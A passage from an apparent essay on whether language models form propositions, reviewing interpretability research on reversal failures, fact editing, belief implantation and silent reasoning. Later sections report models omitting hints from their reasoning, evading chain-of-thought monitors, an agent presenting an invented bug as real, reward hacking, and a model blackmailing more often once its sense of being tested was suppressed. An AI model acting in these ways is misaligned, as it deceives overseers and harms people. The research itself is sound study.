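DISCOVER relies on researchers to choose the roles for each task from their own knowledge, such as "second letter in the list named *x*". A 2020 version of the method learned its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues chose not to use it because they wanted to study how networks represent features rather than which ones. A good fit also doesn't show that a network uses exactly the roles in the formula. If a network counted positions only from the left, a formula whose roles count from both ends could still fit it perfectly by ignoring the distance from the right. The main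 rival schemes for binding vectors are also special cases of this formula, so the method can't distinguish between them.

The inputs were just as controlled, with sentences built from templates with limited vocabularies. The detailed tests on six tasks covered only one language model. We don't know how well such a formula would fit the vectors for a page of ordinary prose, where it is often unclear what the roles should be.

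The most important limit is that the formula mainly captures the structure of the input, because its fillers are the words and numbers in the problem. In 7 + −6 * 3, GPT-OSS might at some point represent the product, −18, but the formula can't provide it directly. The formula adds one contribution for each symbol, and no contribution depends on the values of two numbers at once. So no weighted sum of the vector's entries can always give the product of two numbers. If one did, its results for 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 would have the same total as its results for 1 × 2 and 2 × 1, because each pair of problems contains the same numbers in the same places, but the correct totals are 5 and 4.

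GPT-OSS was nevertheless almost as accurate as usual with the formula's vectors, so it must have been able to do the multiplication while generating the answer. Its own vectors may normally contain the product before then, but if so, the substitution erased it with little effect on accuracy. Similarly, the formula for syllogisms has pairs for the words of the premises and the four possible conclusions, but nothing that marks which conclusion follows.

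## Teaching and changing single facts

The prompt contained everything GPT-OSS needed for those syllogisms and sentences. But a model has to rely on its trained weights to say where the Eiffel Tower is. Ramsey and colleagues argued that weights like these don't hold separate propositions, but their evidence came from a network with 73 adjustable numbers. Researchers have since taught large models a single new fact, or changed an old one, and checked what else changed. If a model stores a fact as a proposition, it should be able to use that fact whichever way round a question is asked, and changing the fact should also change the model's answers about whatever follows from it.

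### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The model saw a further 30 facts in both orders, in separate documents, which should have helped it learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers then asked the model new questions in both directions.

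| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |
| Description first | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |

When a question reversed the order, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same data, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. The result was the same with other model sizes and training settings, and with a much larger dataset.

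GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training data stated these facts in one order or both, and the model may have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. The Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

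A fair test of whether a model can reverse a fact must use a reversed sentence that means the same as the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names is often not enough. The reverse of "The spy helped the poet" is "The poet was helped by the spy", and a model that inferred "The poet helped the spy" would be wrong.

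The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given the sentence about Daphne Barrington, a model can identify the director of "A Journey Through Time". It has vectors for both the name and the title, so attention can match the title in the question to the title in the statement and retrieve the name that goes with it. Training on the sentence instead adjusts the weights to make the title more likely after the name, which need not make the name more likely after the title.

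A memory with four weights shows how this can happen. Let the name be (1, 0) and the title (0, 1), and let a table with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) store the fact. Multiplying the table by the name gives (0, 1), which is the title. Multiplying it by the title gives (0, 0) instead of the name. The reverse fact needs a 1 in the upper right corner, which learning the forward fact did not add. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer, in which training on forward facts alone leaves the weights for the reverse at zero.

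### Two entries or one?

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved models' answers to reversed questions by also training them on every text with the word order reversed but names left intact. The training objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained with a different objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

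A model that answers in both directions may have learned one proposition or two associations. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internals of models trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. These models could answer reversed questions only if training had explicitly made them predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Probes and distances between vectors suggested that the models stored the forward and reverse facts as separate entries, with little sign of a single underlying fact. A remedy can therefore correct the answers without giving the model anything like a proposition.

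Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to how models represent the people and things in a fact. They trained small transformers on artificial facts in which each entity was a single symbol with its own learned vector. The training data contained every fact in both directions for some entities but only one direction for the others, and the models had to supply the missing direction. They achieved a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always comes first in the model's ranking and 0.5 means it always comes second. Transformers can therefore learn to reverse facts.

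The problem arises when names consist of several tokens, as people's names do. In "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", Mary Stone is the answer, and a vector for her emerges in the upper layers as the model prepares to write her name. When she is the subject of a sentence, the model assembles a vector for her from her name in its lower layers. Wang and Sun conjecture that the model fails to connect the two vectors, so what it learns about her as an answer doesn't help when she is the subject. They call this a failure of binding, by which they mean tying together several vectors for the same person rather than tying a person to a role.

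They also blame overlapping names. If two people's names activate many of the same units, training on one person also shifts the other's vector, in proportion to the overlap. In their experiments, performance fell steadily as more entities shared parts of their names. Their redesigned network, which predicts the vector of the next concept instead of the next word, did learn reversal from names, but the researchers had to specify where in the network the concept vectors were.

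If Wang and Sun are right, stored facts lack the role-filler independence that a sentence-like code needs. GPT-OSS came close to that independence for words in its prompt.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

To change a fact that a model already knows, researchers first tried to find where the model stores it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which compares three kinds of run. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it works like this:

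1. Clean run: the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Paris". The researchers save its activation vectors at every word and layer.
2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" before the first layer, which makes "Paris" much less likely.
3. Restored run: they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one word and one layer. The rise in the probability of "Paris" measures how much that vector contributes.

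Across 1,000 statements, noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector from layer 15, at the last word of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that word, restoring the output of the small networks that process each position separately recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that when the model reaches the end of a name, these networks in its middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and attention later carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

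They tested this with an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one table of weights *W* in such a network as a memory. A vector *k* for the subject serves as a key, and the product *Wk* is what the memory returns. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The researchers average the network's internal activations at "Tower" over 50 short texts that end in the tower's name.
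2. Find the new value. They search for an output vector *v* that makes the model continue the prompt with "Rome" but hardly changes how it continues "The Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Change the weights so that the key returns the new value.

Leaving out a correction for which keys are common in ordinary text, the new table is

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying this by *k* gives exactly *v*. The output for a key at right angles to *k* stays the same, and the output for a key that overlaps with *k* includes part of the change.

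The edit also changed how the model responded to prompts that did not restate the new fact. Meng and colleagues report that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then treated the tower as being in Rome when the prompt was about travelling there from Berlin, and suggested Roman sights when asked what was nearby. On a test set of false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary further training on the false facts lowered that figure to 40.4%.

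However, the effect depends on the prompt naming the subject. In a forum post, *But is it really in Rome?*, a researcher who repeated the edit, mostly on GPT-2, found that it seemed to disappear when the prompt didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. Given a prompt about a famous tower in Rome, the model named the Colosseum, and it still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris if the prompt started from Paris. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model said English when the prompt named her and French when it described her by one of her films. The tests were few and informal, and the researcher warns that results varied with the wording. But Meng and colleagues say that their edits work in one direction only, so changing a fact both ways takes two edits.

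### Does the edit rewrite the original fact?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that using causal tracing to locate a fact in a model barely helps predict whether editing a given layer will change that fact. The study covered 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of them outside the layers that editing methods usually change, yet editing the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between the layer's importance for a fact, as measured by tracing, and the success of an edit there was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

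A likely reason is that every layer of a transformer adds to the same running sum. An edit at layer 6 can add enough "Rome" to outweigh any "Paris" that comes from elsewhere, without changing the weights that stored "Paris". A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about the form of the original fact. A failed edit is also poor evidence, because the editing method may have put the new fact in a worse form than training would have.

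### What follows from a changed fact

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits carry over to related facts. One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The study counted only successful edits, and only questions about related facts that the model could answer before the edit. The table gives average accuracy in GPT-2 XL for ROME and two other editing methods.

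| What should hold after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince is also Nicholas's sibling | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Nicholas's profession is the profession of a sibling of Prince | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Prince's mother is the same as before | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

Edits did carry over to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better, but the editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy across all the models.

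The last row of the table is the most revealing, because it requires the model only to leave a fact unchanged. ROME's design suggests why this is hard. The memory returns a single vector for the key "Prince", and that vector has to supply everything the layer contributes about him, including his siblings and his mother. Replacing it to change one fact puts the others at risk, though the second step of the method tries to protect them. We ordinarily think of beliefs as separable. These edits could often leave facts about similar subjects unchanged, but they were much worse at preserving other facts about the same subject.

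When an edit failed, the model usually didn't give its old answer either. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model gave its original answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and wrote something wrong or irrelevant in the rest.

The best method put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. In LLaMA, it beat ROME by an average of 29 points. GPT-3 with the fact in its prompt averaged between 78% and 90% on the three parts of the test, although it did much worse on the purely logical questions, partly because it often declined to answer them. LLaMA could therefore work out many of these consequences from a fact in its prompt, but it lacked a stored version of the fact that it could use in the same way. Researchers are still trying to close this gap, for example in *Revisiting Ripple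 Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

### Implanting a belief with documents

Synthetic document finetuning is a more successful way to implant a fact, and it resembles how models ordinarily learn facts. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, and the target model trains on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with weight editing by AlphaEdit, a successor of ROME, and with the most convincing of 20 prompts. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For the finetuning, they used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

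They measured "depth of belief" in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks where the fact mattered but was not mentioned. For example, a model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. Finally, they used probes to test whether the model represented the implanted claim like claims it already treated as true.

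Prompted models did well on generality but often gave up the claim under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often teaching the model one aspect of a claim but not a coherent set of consequences. Models trained on documents usually passed the tests of both generality and robustness. They argued against the second model, citing details from their documents. Longer reasoning made little difference when the researchers tried it on another model, Qwen3-32B.

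Claims that contradict basic knowledge were much harder to implant than less absurd ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If the model held one belief about gravity, it should have treated the law the same way in both cases.

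Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They did the same for prompted models, which later abandoned the claim, so this result alone is weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes to separate implanted false facts from true ones, some of which were also implanted, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. These probes detected most of the false facts. But with document training, they missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

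A probe's ability to pick out an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Synthetic documents use more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on some trace of this. But one part of the probe's direction corresponded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. That would be an early sign that the model marks claims by attitude, such as belief or supposition, which the experiments on truth directions did not test for.

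Later work suggests that such beliefs have limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to teach a model that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers) is compatible with good behaviour. According to the paper's title, the model still misbehaved more widely after it learned to hack rewards. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents that each followed a tag stating the relevant false fact, to make the model give the prompt more weight. This worked better than plain prompting, but the model gave in to pushback more easily than models given ordinary document training.

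### Propositions, wordings or something between

The results on paraphrases contradict the hypothesis that models store facts only as strings of words. We would not expect a model that had only memorised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to direct a traveller from Berlin to Rome to see the tower. The model's belief in the false baking temperature also affected its code for an oven, even though code is very unlike the documents used to teach the belief.

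Models' failures at reversal count against the hypothesis that they store separate propositions. *Daphne Barrington directed it* and *it was directed by Daphne Barrington* express the same proposition, so a model that had stored it should be able to get from the title to the name. The model might have the proposition but be able to find it only by starting from the name, as a library might list a book only under its author. People also recall some things better in one direction. But then we would expect models that learn both directions to have one shared entry that they can reach from either the name or the title, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of one.

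The evidence better fits a view between these views, in which associations lead from a subject to a bundle of its properties. This explains why paraphrases work as long as they name the subject, why reversal fails, and why changing one property of Prince disturbs others. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared the features active in a model before and after the Eiffel Tower edit, where a feature is a pattern that a second network extracts from the activations. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and features for French history disappeared. This also fits the bundle view, but it is only mild support, because anyone who learned that the tower was in Rome might start thinking about the Church.

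Document training is the hardest case to classify. Its broad effects are what we would expect if the model had learned a proposition and reasoned from it, but a large number of directed associations could produce much the same effects. The descriptions from which Slocum and colleagues generated their documents included implications of the false fact, so the model may have learned many of the consequences directly. They also found that variety among the documents was a major reason for the broad effects, and thousands of varied documents are likely to state a fact in both orders. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, for a single false fact.

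### From stored facts to passing states

These results don't settle whether a model forms propositions while it runs. A model that fails to reverse facts stored in its weights can still reverse facts given in its prompt, so it can't handle every fact in the form it uses for storage. During a run, it might combine the outputs of its one-way associations into a proposition, such as that the tower is in Rome, or it might move from one association to the next without ever representing that proposition.

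Causal tracing gives indirect evidence about these passing states, because it restores activation vectors rather than changing the weights. The vector that matters most is at the last word of "The Eiffel Tower", before the model has processed "is in the city of". In a language model of this kind, each vector depends only on the text up to that point, so this one can't be an answer to the question of where the tower is. It probably carries many properties at once, including some tendency towards "Paris", and attention selects among them when the model processes the rest of the prompt.

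It is unclear whether this vector contains the relation as a separate part. The forum post describes an experiment on a model that had been edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Given the prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the model continued with "Rome". In that case, the edit had supplied the city without linking it to the museum.

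## Intermediate steps of reasoning, silent and written

Large models can name the capital of the state containing Dallas in a single pass, without writing the word "Texas". They might represent Texas along the way, combining two facts from their weights, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or they might just associate Dallas with Austin because texts often mention the two together.

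### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for a representation of Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces the small networks at each position in the model with a second network that is easier to interpret. The second network learns to reproduce what the originals compute, using features that each respond mostly to one recognisable topic. The researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

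Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features that promote the names of capitals to favour "Austin". The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence of a silent step, one that occurs in the activations but not in the text. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Whatever the copy fails to reproduce remains unexplained. The analysis also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why information moved from one word to another. Models seem to use attention to match binding labels, so circuit tracing is not well suited to finding out how they tie a concept to its role.

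How often models can reason through an unwritten intermediate step depends on the subject of that step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang and colleagues (2024) used questions whose first and last items were unlikely to have appeared together in training. When the best models had learned both facts needed for an answer, they could combine them silently about 80% of the time if the unstated item connecting the facts was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year. Later models may do better.

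### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that can reveal silent steps without researchers first choosing a concept to look for. The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates how strongly a vector in a middle layer pushes the model toward writing each token in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text.

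To build the lens, they calculated how much the final layer's vectors would change if each number in a middle-layer vector changed slightly. They included the effects on later words and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂(final vector at position *t′*) / ∂(middle vector at position *t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*.

Multiplying a middle-layer vector by *J* estimates the vector's usual effect on the final vectors. The model's last step can then turn this estimate into a score for each token. The averaging matters because a vector's effect varies with the text. In a question about legs, a vector for *spider* may make the model more likely to write "8", but over a thousand unrelated texts its most consistent effect should be to make "spider" more likely.

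Every token therefore has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the patterns that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can form together. They compare it to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose exists in the brain, a small store of information that many processes can use, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it showed only the word that the model was about to write. The silent steps appeared in the layers between.

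### Swapping a spider for an ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers exchanged the spider and ant components of the vectors. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and a vector is

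3 × *spider* + 0.5 × *ant* + everything else.

The swap turns it into

0.5 × *spider* + 3 × *ant* + everything else.

The model then answered "6". The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

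Swapping the direction for *spider* took effect earlier than swapping the answer "8" itself, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. If the first swap had worked only because the *spider* direction already contained some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The model might also represent the spider in ways that the lens doesn't detect. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues made a separate probe for each missing link by averaging vectors from prompts that implied it in different ways. The part of the probe in the J-space had most of the effect on the answers, though it typically held only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the change from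 spreading back into the J-space.

Some silent steps occurred in sequence. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 highest at one layer, 42 at a later layer and 49 at a still later one. These are interim results in Dennett's sense, and the tensor product formula for GPT-OSS could not supply this kind of content.

Other steps were about what to write. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed *fight* before the model had begun the second line. Replacing *fight* with *light* changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. A silent word can therefore be part of a plan, and a plan is neither true nor false.

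### One "France" for several questions

A reusable part should serve more than one purpose. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the same edit, replacing *France* with *China*, changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. If the model had stored a separate copy of the country for each question, the edit should have changed at most one of the four answers.

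This example is among the most favourable in the full study, which tested swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, using four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The swaps gave the predicted answer in 42 of 48 cases for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for numbers, or 76 of 192 overall. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101.

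Swaps usually failed when the original word was only weakly present in the lens. This suggests that the model either handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't match the words for them. The country results are still good evidence of inferential promiscuity, one of the six properties Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list for a language of thought. They also fit role-filler independence, although all four questions use the country in much the same way, by asking for a fact about it such as its capital or language.

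### What the model can do without them

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every word, over a band of middle layers. They spared the tokens the model was likely to write next, so that the damage would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model did about as well as before at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, classifying its sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage. But it did worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 on summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets.

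Gurnee and colleagues classify recalling a single fact as an automatic task that doesn't need the J-space, but trivia questions were among the tasks on which performance fell sharply. Trivia questions require the model to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list, as it does in multiple-choice questions, and that difference may matter more than whether the task involves reasoning.

A test with Spanish passages separates the two kinds of task more clearly because every task depends on the same fact. The researchers replaced *Spanish* with *French* while the model processed each question.

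| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give that language's word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally often for each kind of task. A probe would therefore have found the fact every time, even though the model used this version of it for only some of the tasks.

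The lens can also miss information that a model is using. To continue a text with lines of equal length, Sonnet 4.5 has to track the length of each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines. This resembles Dennett's distinction between tacit know-how and explicit representation, within a single model.

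These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. The company has released its code and a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can test whether the same pattern appears in other models.

### Steps written out as sentences

A model that reasons in text may write "The spy helped the poet, so the spy gets a medal" before it answers. It then processes that sentence like any other text in its input. Such sentences clearly express propositions, but they may not determine the answer, because a model could settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it.

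With its J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model does not have to hold the steps silently when it can write them down.

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues tested how much individual sentences in a model's written reasoning influence its final answer. They had the model regenerate its reasoning many times from just before a given sentence, then compared the final answers when the new sentence kept the original's meaning with those when it didn't. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have the most influence. A written chain of reasoning can therefore contain many steps that make little difference to the answer.

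A model's written reasoning can also omit something that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The written reasoning was therefore often incomplete, though the sentences the models did write may still have affected their answers.

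Part of the explanation may be that using a hint is easy. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that a model needs to reach one. When a task is too hard to do silently, a model has to write out the relevant steps, although it might still disguise them.

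A model can write a correct conclusion in its reasoning and then fail to act on it. In one transcript from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model worked on a geometry problem whose answer was 24. It derived 24 repeatedly but kept writing 48, and at one point it announced that it would now state the answer as 24. Its final answer was 48, so something other than the correct statements in the transcript determined what it wrote. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

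Sentences can also influence silent steps without appearing in the text. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. The model had to report on the work, and a grader scored each report from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the invented bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as *ethical* and *honestly* became more active in the lens, and removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. As far as the lens could show, the effect of training on whole paragraphs depended on a collection of single words.

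### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

When a model writes down a reasoning step, it discards most of what it has computed. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it contains thousands of numbers. Some researchers have therefore built models that skip the text. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar, Su and colleagues (2024) modified GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so that it could use its last vector directly as its next input.

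On logic problems that required searching through many possible paths, the model that reasoned in vectors was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a version that wrote out its steps. One explanation is that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a sentence usually describes only one. On school mathematics, the text version did better, scoring 42.9% to the vector version's 34.1%. A model that answered immediately scored only 16.5%.

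These results show that a model doesn't have to write sentences to benefit from extra steps. But written sentences helped the model learn to solve the problems, since training started with written reasoning and gradually replaced it with vectors, and the method worked much less well without that preparation. We also can't tell from the scores what form the vectors take, because a vector that holds several possible steps could still represent each one as a combination of fillers and roles.

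Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language, and he attributes this to the way language compresses information. The sentence "Your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits. Fifteen seconds of low-quality video showing the theft takes up about 12 million, most of which encode details such as the thief's appearance. Language omits what doesn't matter for most inferences and leaves far fewer possible continuations, which makes prediction feasible.

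Fodor held that nobody could learn a language without already having a language of thought, an inner language to think in. Rothschild regards language models as proof that it can be done without one, because they learn to reason from text without starting with any such system. This is a strong objection to the claim that an inner language has to come first. It leaves open whether training creates one, because a model that starts with random weights could still develop sentence-like states.

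He says that a system that reasoned as broadly without language training would refute his premise about other kinds of AI. In a 2026 note, he adds that models trained to predict video would now deserve discussion but would probably not change his main argument, and that those which reason in text support it. Models that reason in text do show that written sentences are useful, but the vector experiment suggests that the compression he values has a drawback when a problem requires keeping several possibilities open.

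### Concepts or propositions?

Whether models also form propositions silently depends on how they combine the words that the lens shows. Chalmers's point about *kill* and *humans* applies here too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing *spider*, *legs* and *eight* does not show how the model combines them. They think models plausibly arrange such contents into relations and roles, but say the lens would not detect this.

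The two-step questions don't require such an arrangement. In effect, the model calculates

legs(animal that spins webs) = legs(*spider*) = 8.

In each of these examples, the silent step produces only a thing (*spider*, 21, or *Texas* in the question about Dallas), and the relation comes from the prompt. None of these is true or false by itself. The 21 in the arithmetic problem, for instance, doesn't contain the information that it is the sum of 4 and 17.

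The silent word might, however, get its subject from its position. If *spider* becomes active at the words "animal that spins webs", the model might in effect be judging that this animal is a spider, which could be false. On this reading, which is reasonable, the state would be something like a one-word sentence. But the researchers made each swap at every position in the prompt, so their results don't show whether it matters where the word is active. The questions also didn't require the model to keep two animals apart.

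There is some evidence that position matters. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Jack Lindsey in which a model stored a person's name and traits in one form while the text was about that person and in another form afterwards. The model could use only the first form to answer direct questions about that person. Separate forms for current and earlier subjects would help keep the model from confusing people with each other, but they would not by themselves record who helped whom.

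The negation experiments test instructions rather than negated statements. In one, a sentence implied France without naming it, and Sonnet 4.5 had to name either the country described or one that was *not* described. Removing *France* from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the first task but made the model about five times as likely to fail the second by saying "France". The model therefore uses an active *France* to avoid the word as well as to produce it. Someone who saw only *France* in the lens could not tell whether the model was selecting it or ruling it out, so whatever represents the "not" must be elsewhere.

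Silent words can express judgments about a whole situation. When Anthropic placed Sonnet 4.5 in an artificial scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail, *fake* and *fictional* appeared in the lens. After the researchers removed these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Here *fake* expresses the proposition that the scenario is fake. It can do so without any binding because there is only one thing it could apply to.

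In another experiment, the prompt told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, and *python* became much more active in the lens. A probe for Python code that excluded the J-space responded strongly to real Python, but its response hardly changed here. The model could therefore represent the idea without changing how it otherwise represented the code. If this also holds for statements, a model might distinguish supposing from believing partly by where it represents the content, without attaching a mark to a proposition.

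The best evidence for longer silent contents comes from an extension called the oracle lens. It uses a trained language model to generate short phrases whose vectors add up to approximately the original activation vector. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance after a statistical adjustment. When a user of Haiku 4.5 mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic" and, separately, "that's dangerous!" In the blackmail scenario, one was "blackmail him by revealing". These phrases contain relations that a list of words leaves out. However, a language model trained to produce phrases would produce them whether or not the vector had grammatical parts. Each phrase also corresponds to a single direction, which could be an atomic code for the whole phrase.

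The silent steps that researchers have clearly identified are therefore concepts, which a model can sometimes use as one-word judgments. The experiments neither show nor rule out a silent conclusion that binds a subject to a predicate. The original lens detects only contents that correspond to a single token, and over 90% of the variance in the vectors lies outside the J-space. No single token corresponds to the labels that bind a name to a country, so the lens would have missed them even if the model had been using them.

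## Experiments that could decide the question

Even with a lens that showed how a model combines *spider* with *legs*, researchers would face the harder problem of interpreting the network's vectors without reading their own algorithm into them. They have to translate the vectors into some other vocabulary to say what the network is doing, and a flexible enough translation can make almost any network appear to run almost any algorithm. A test for sentence-like representations is therefore useful only if it could also fail to find them.

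### Swapping the result of one step

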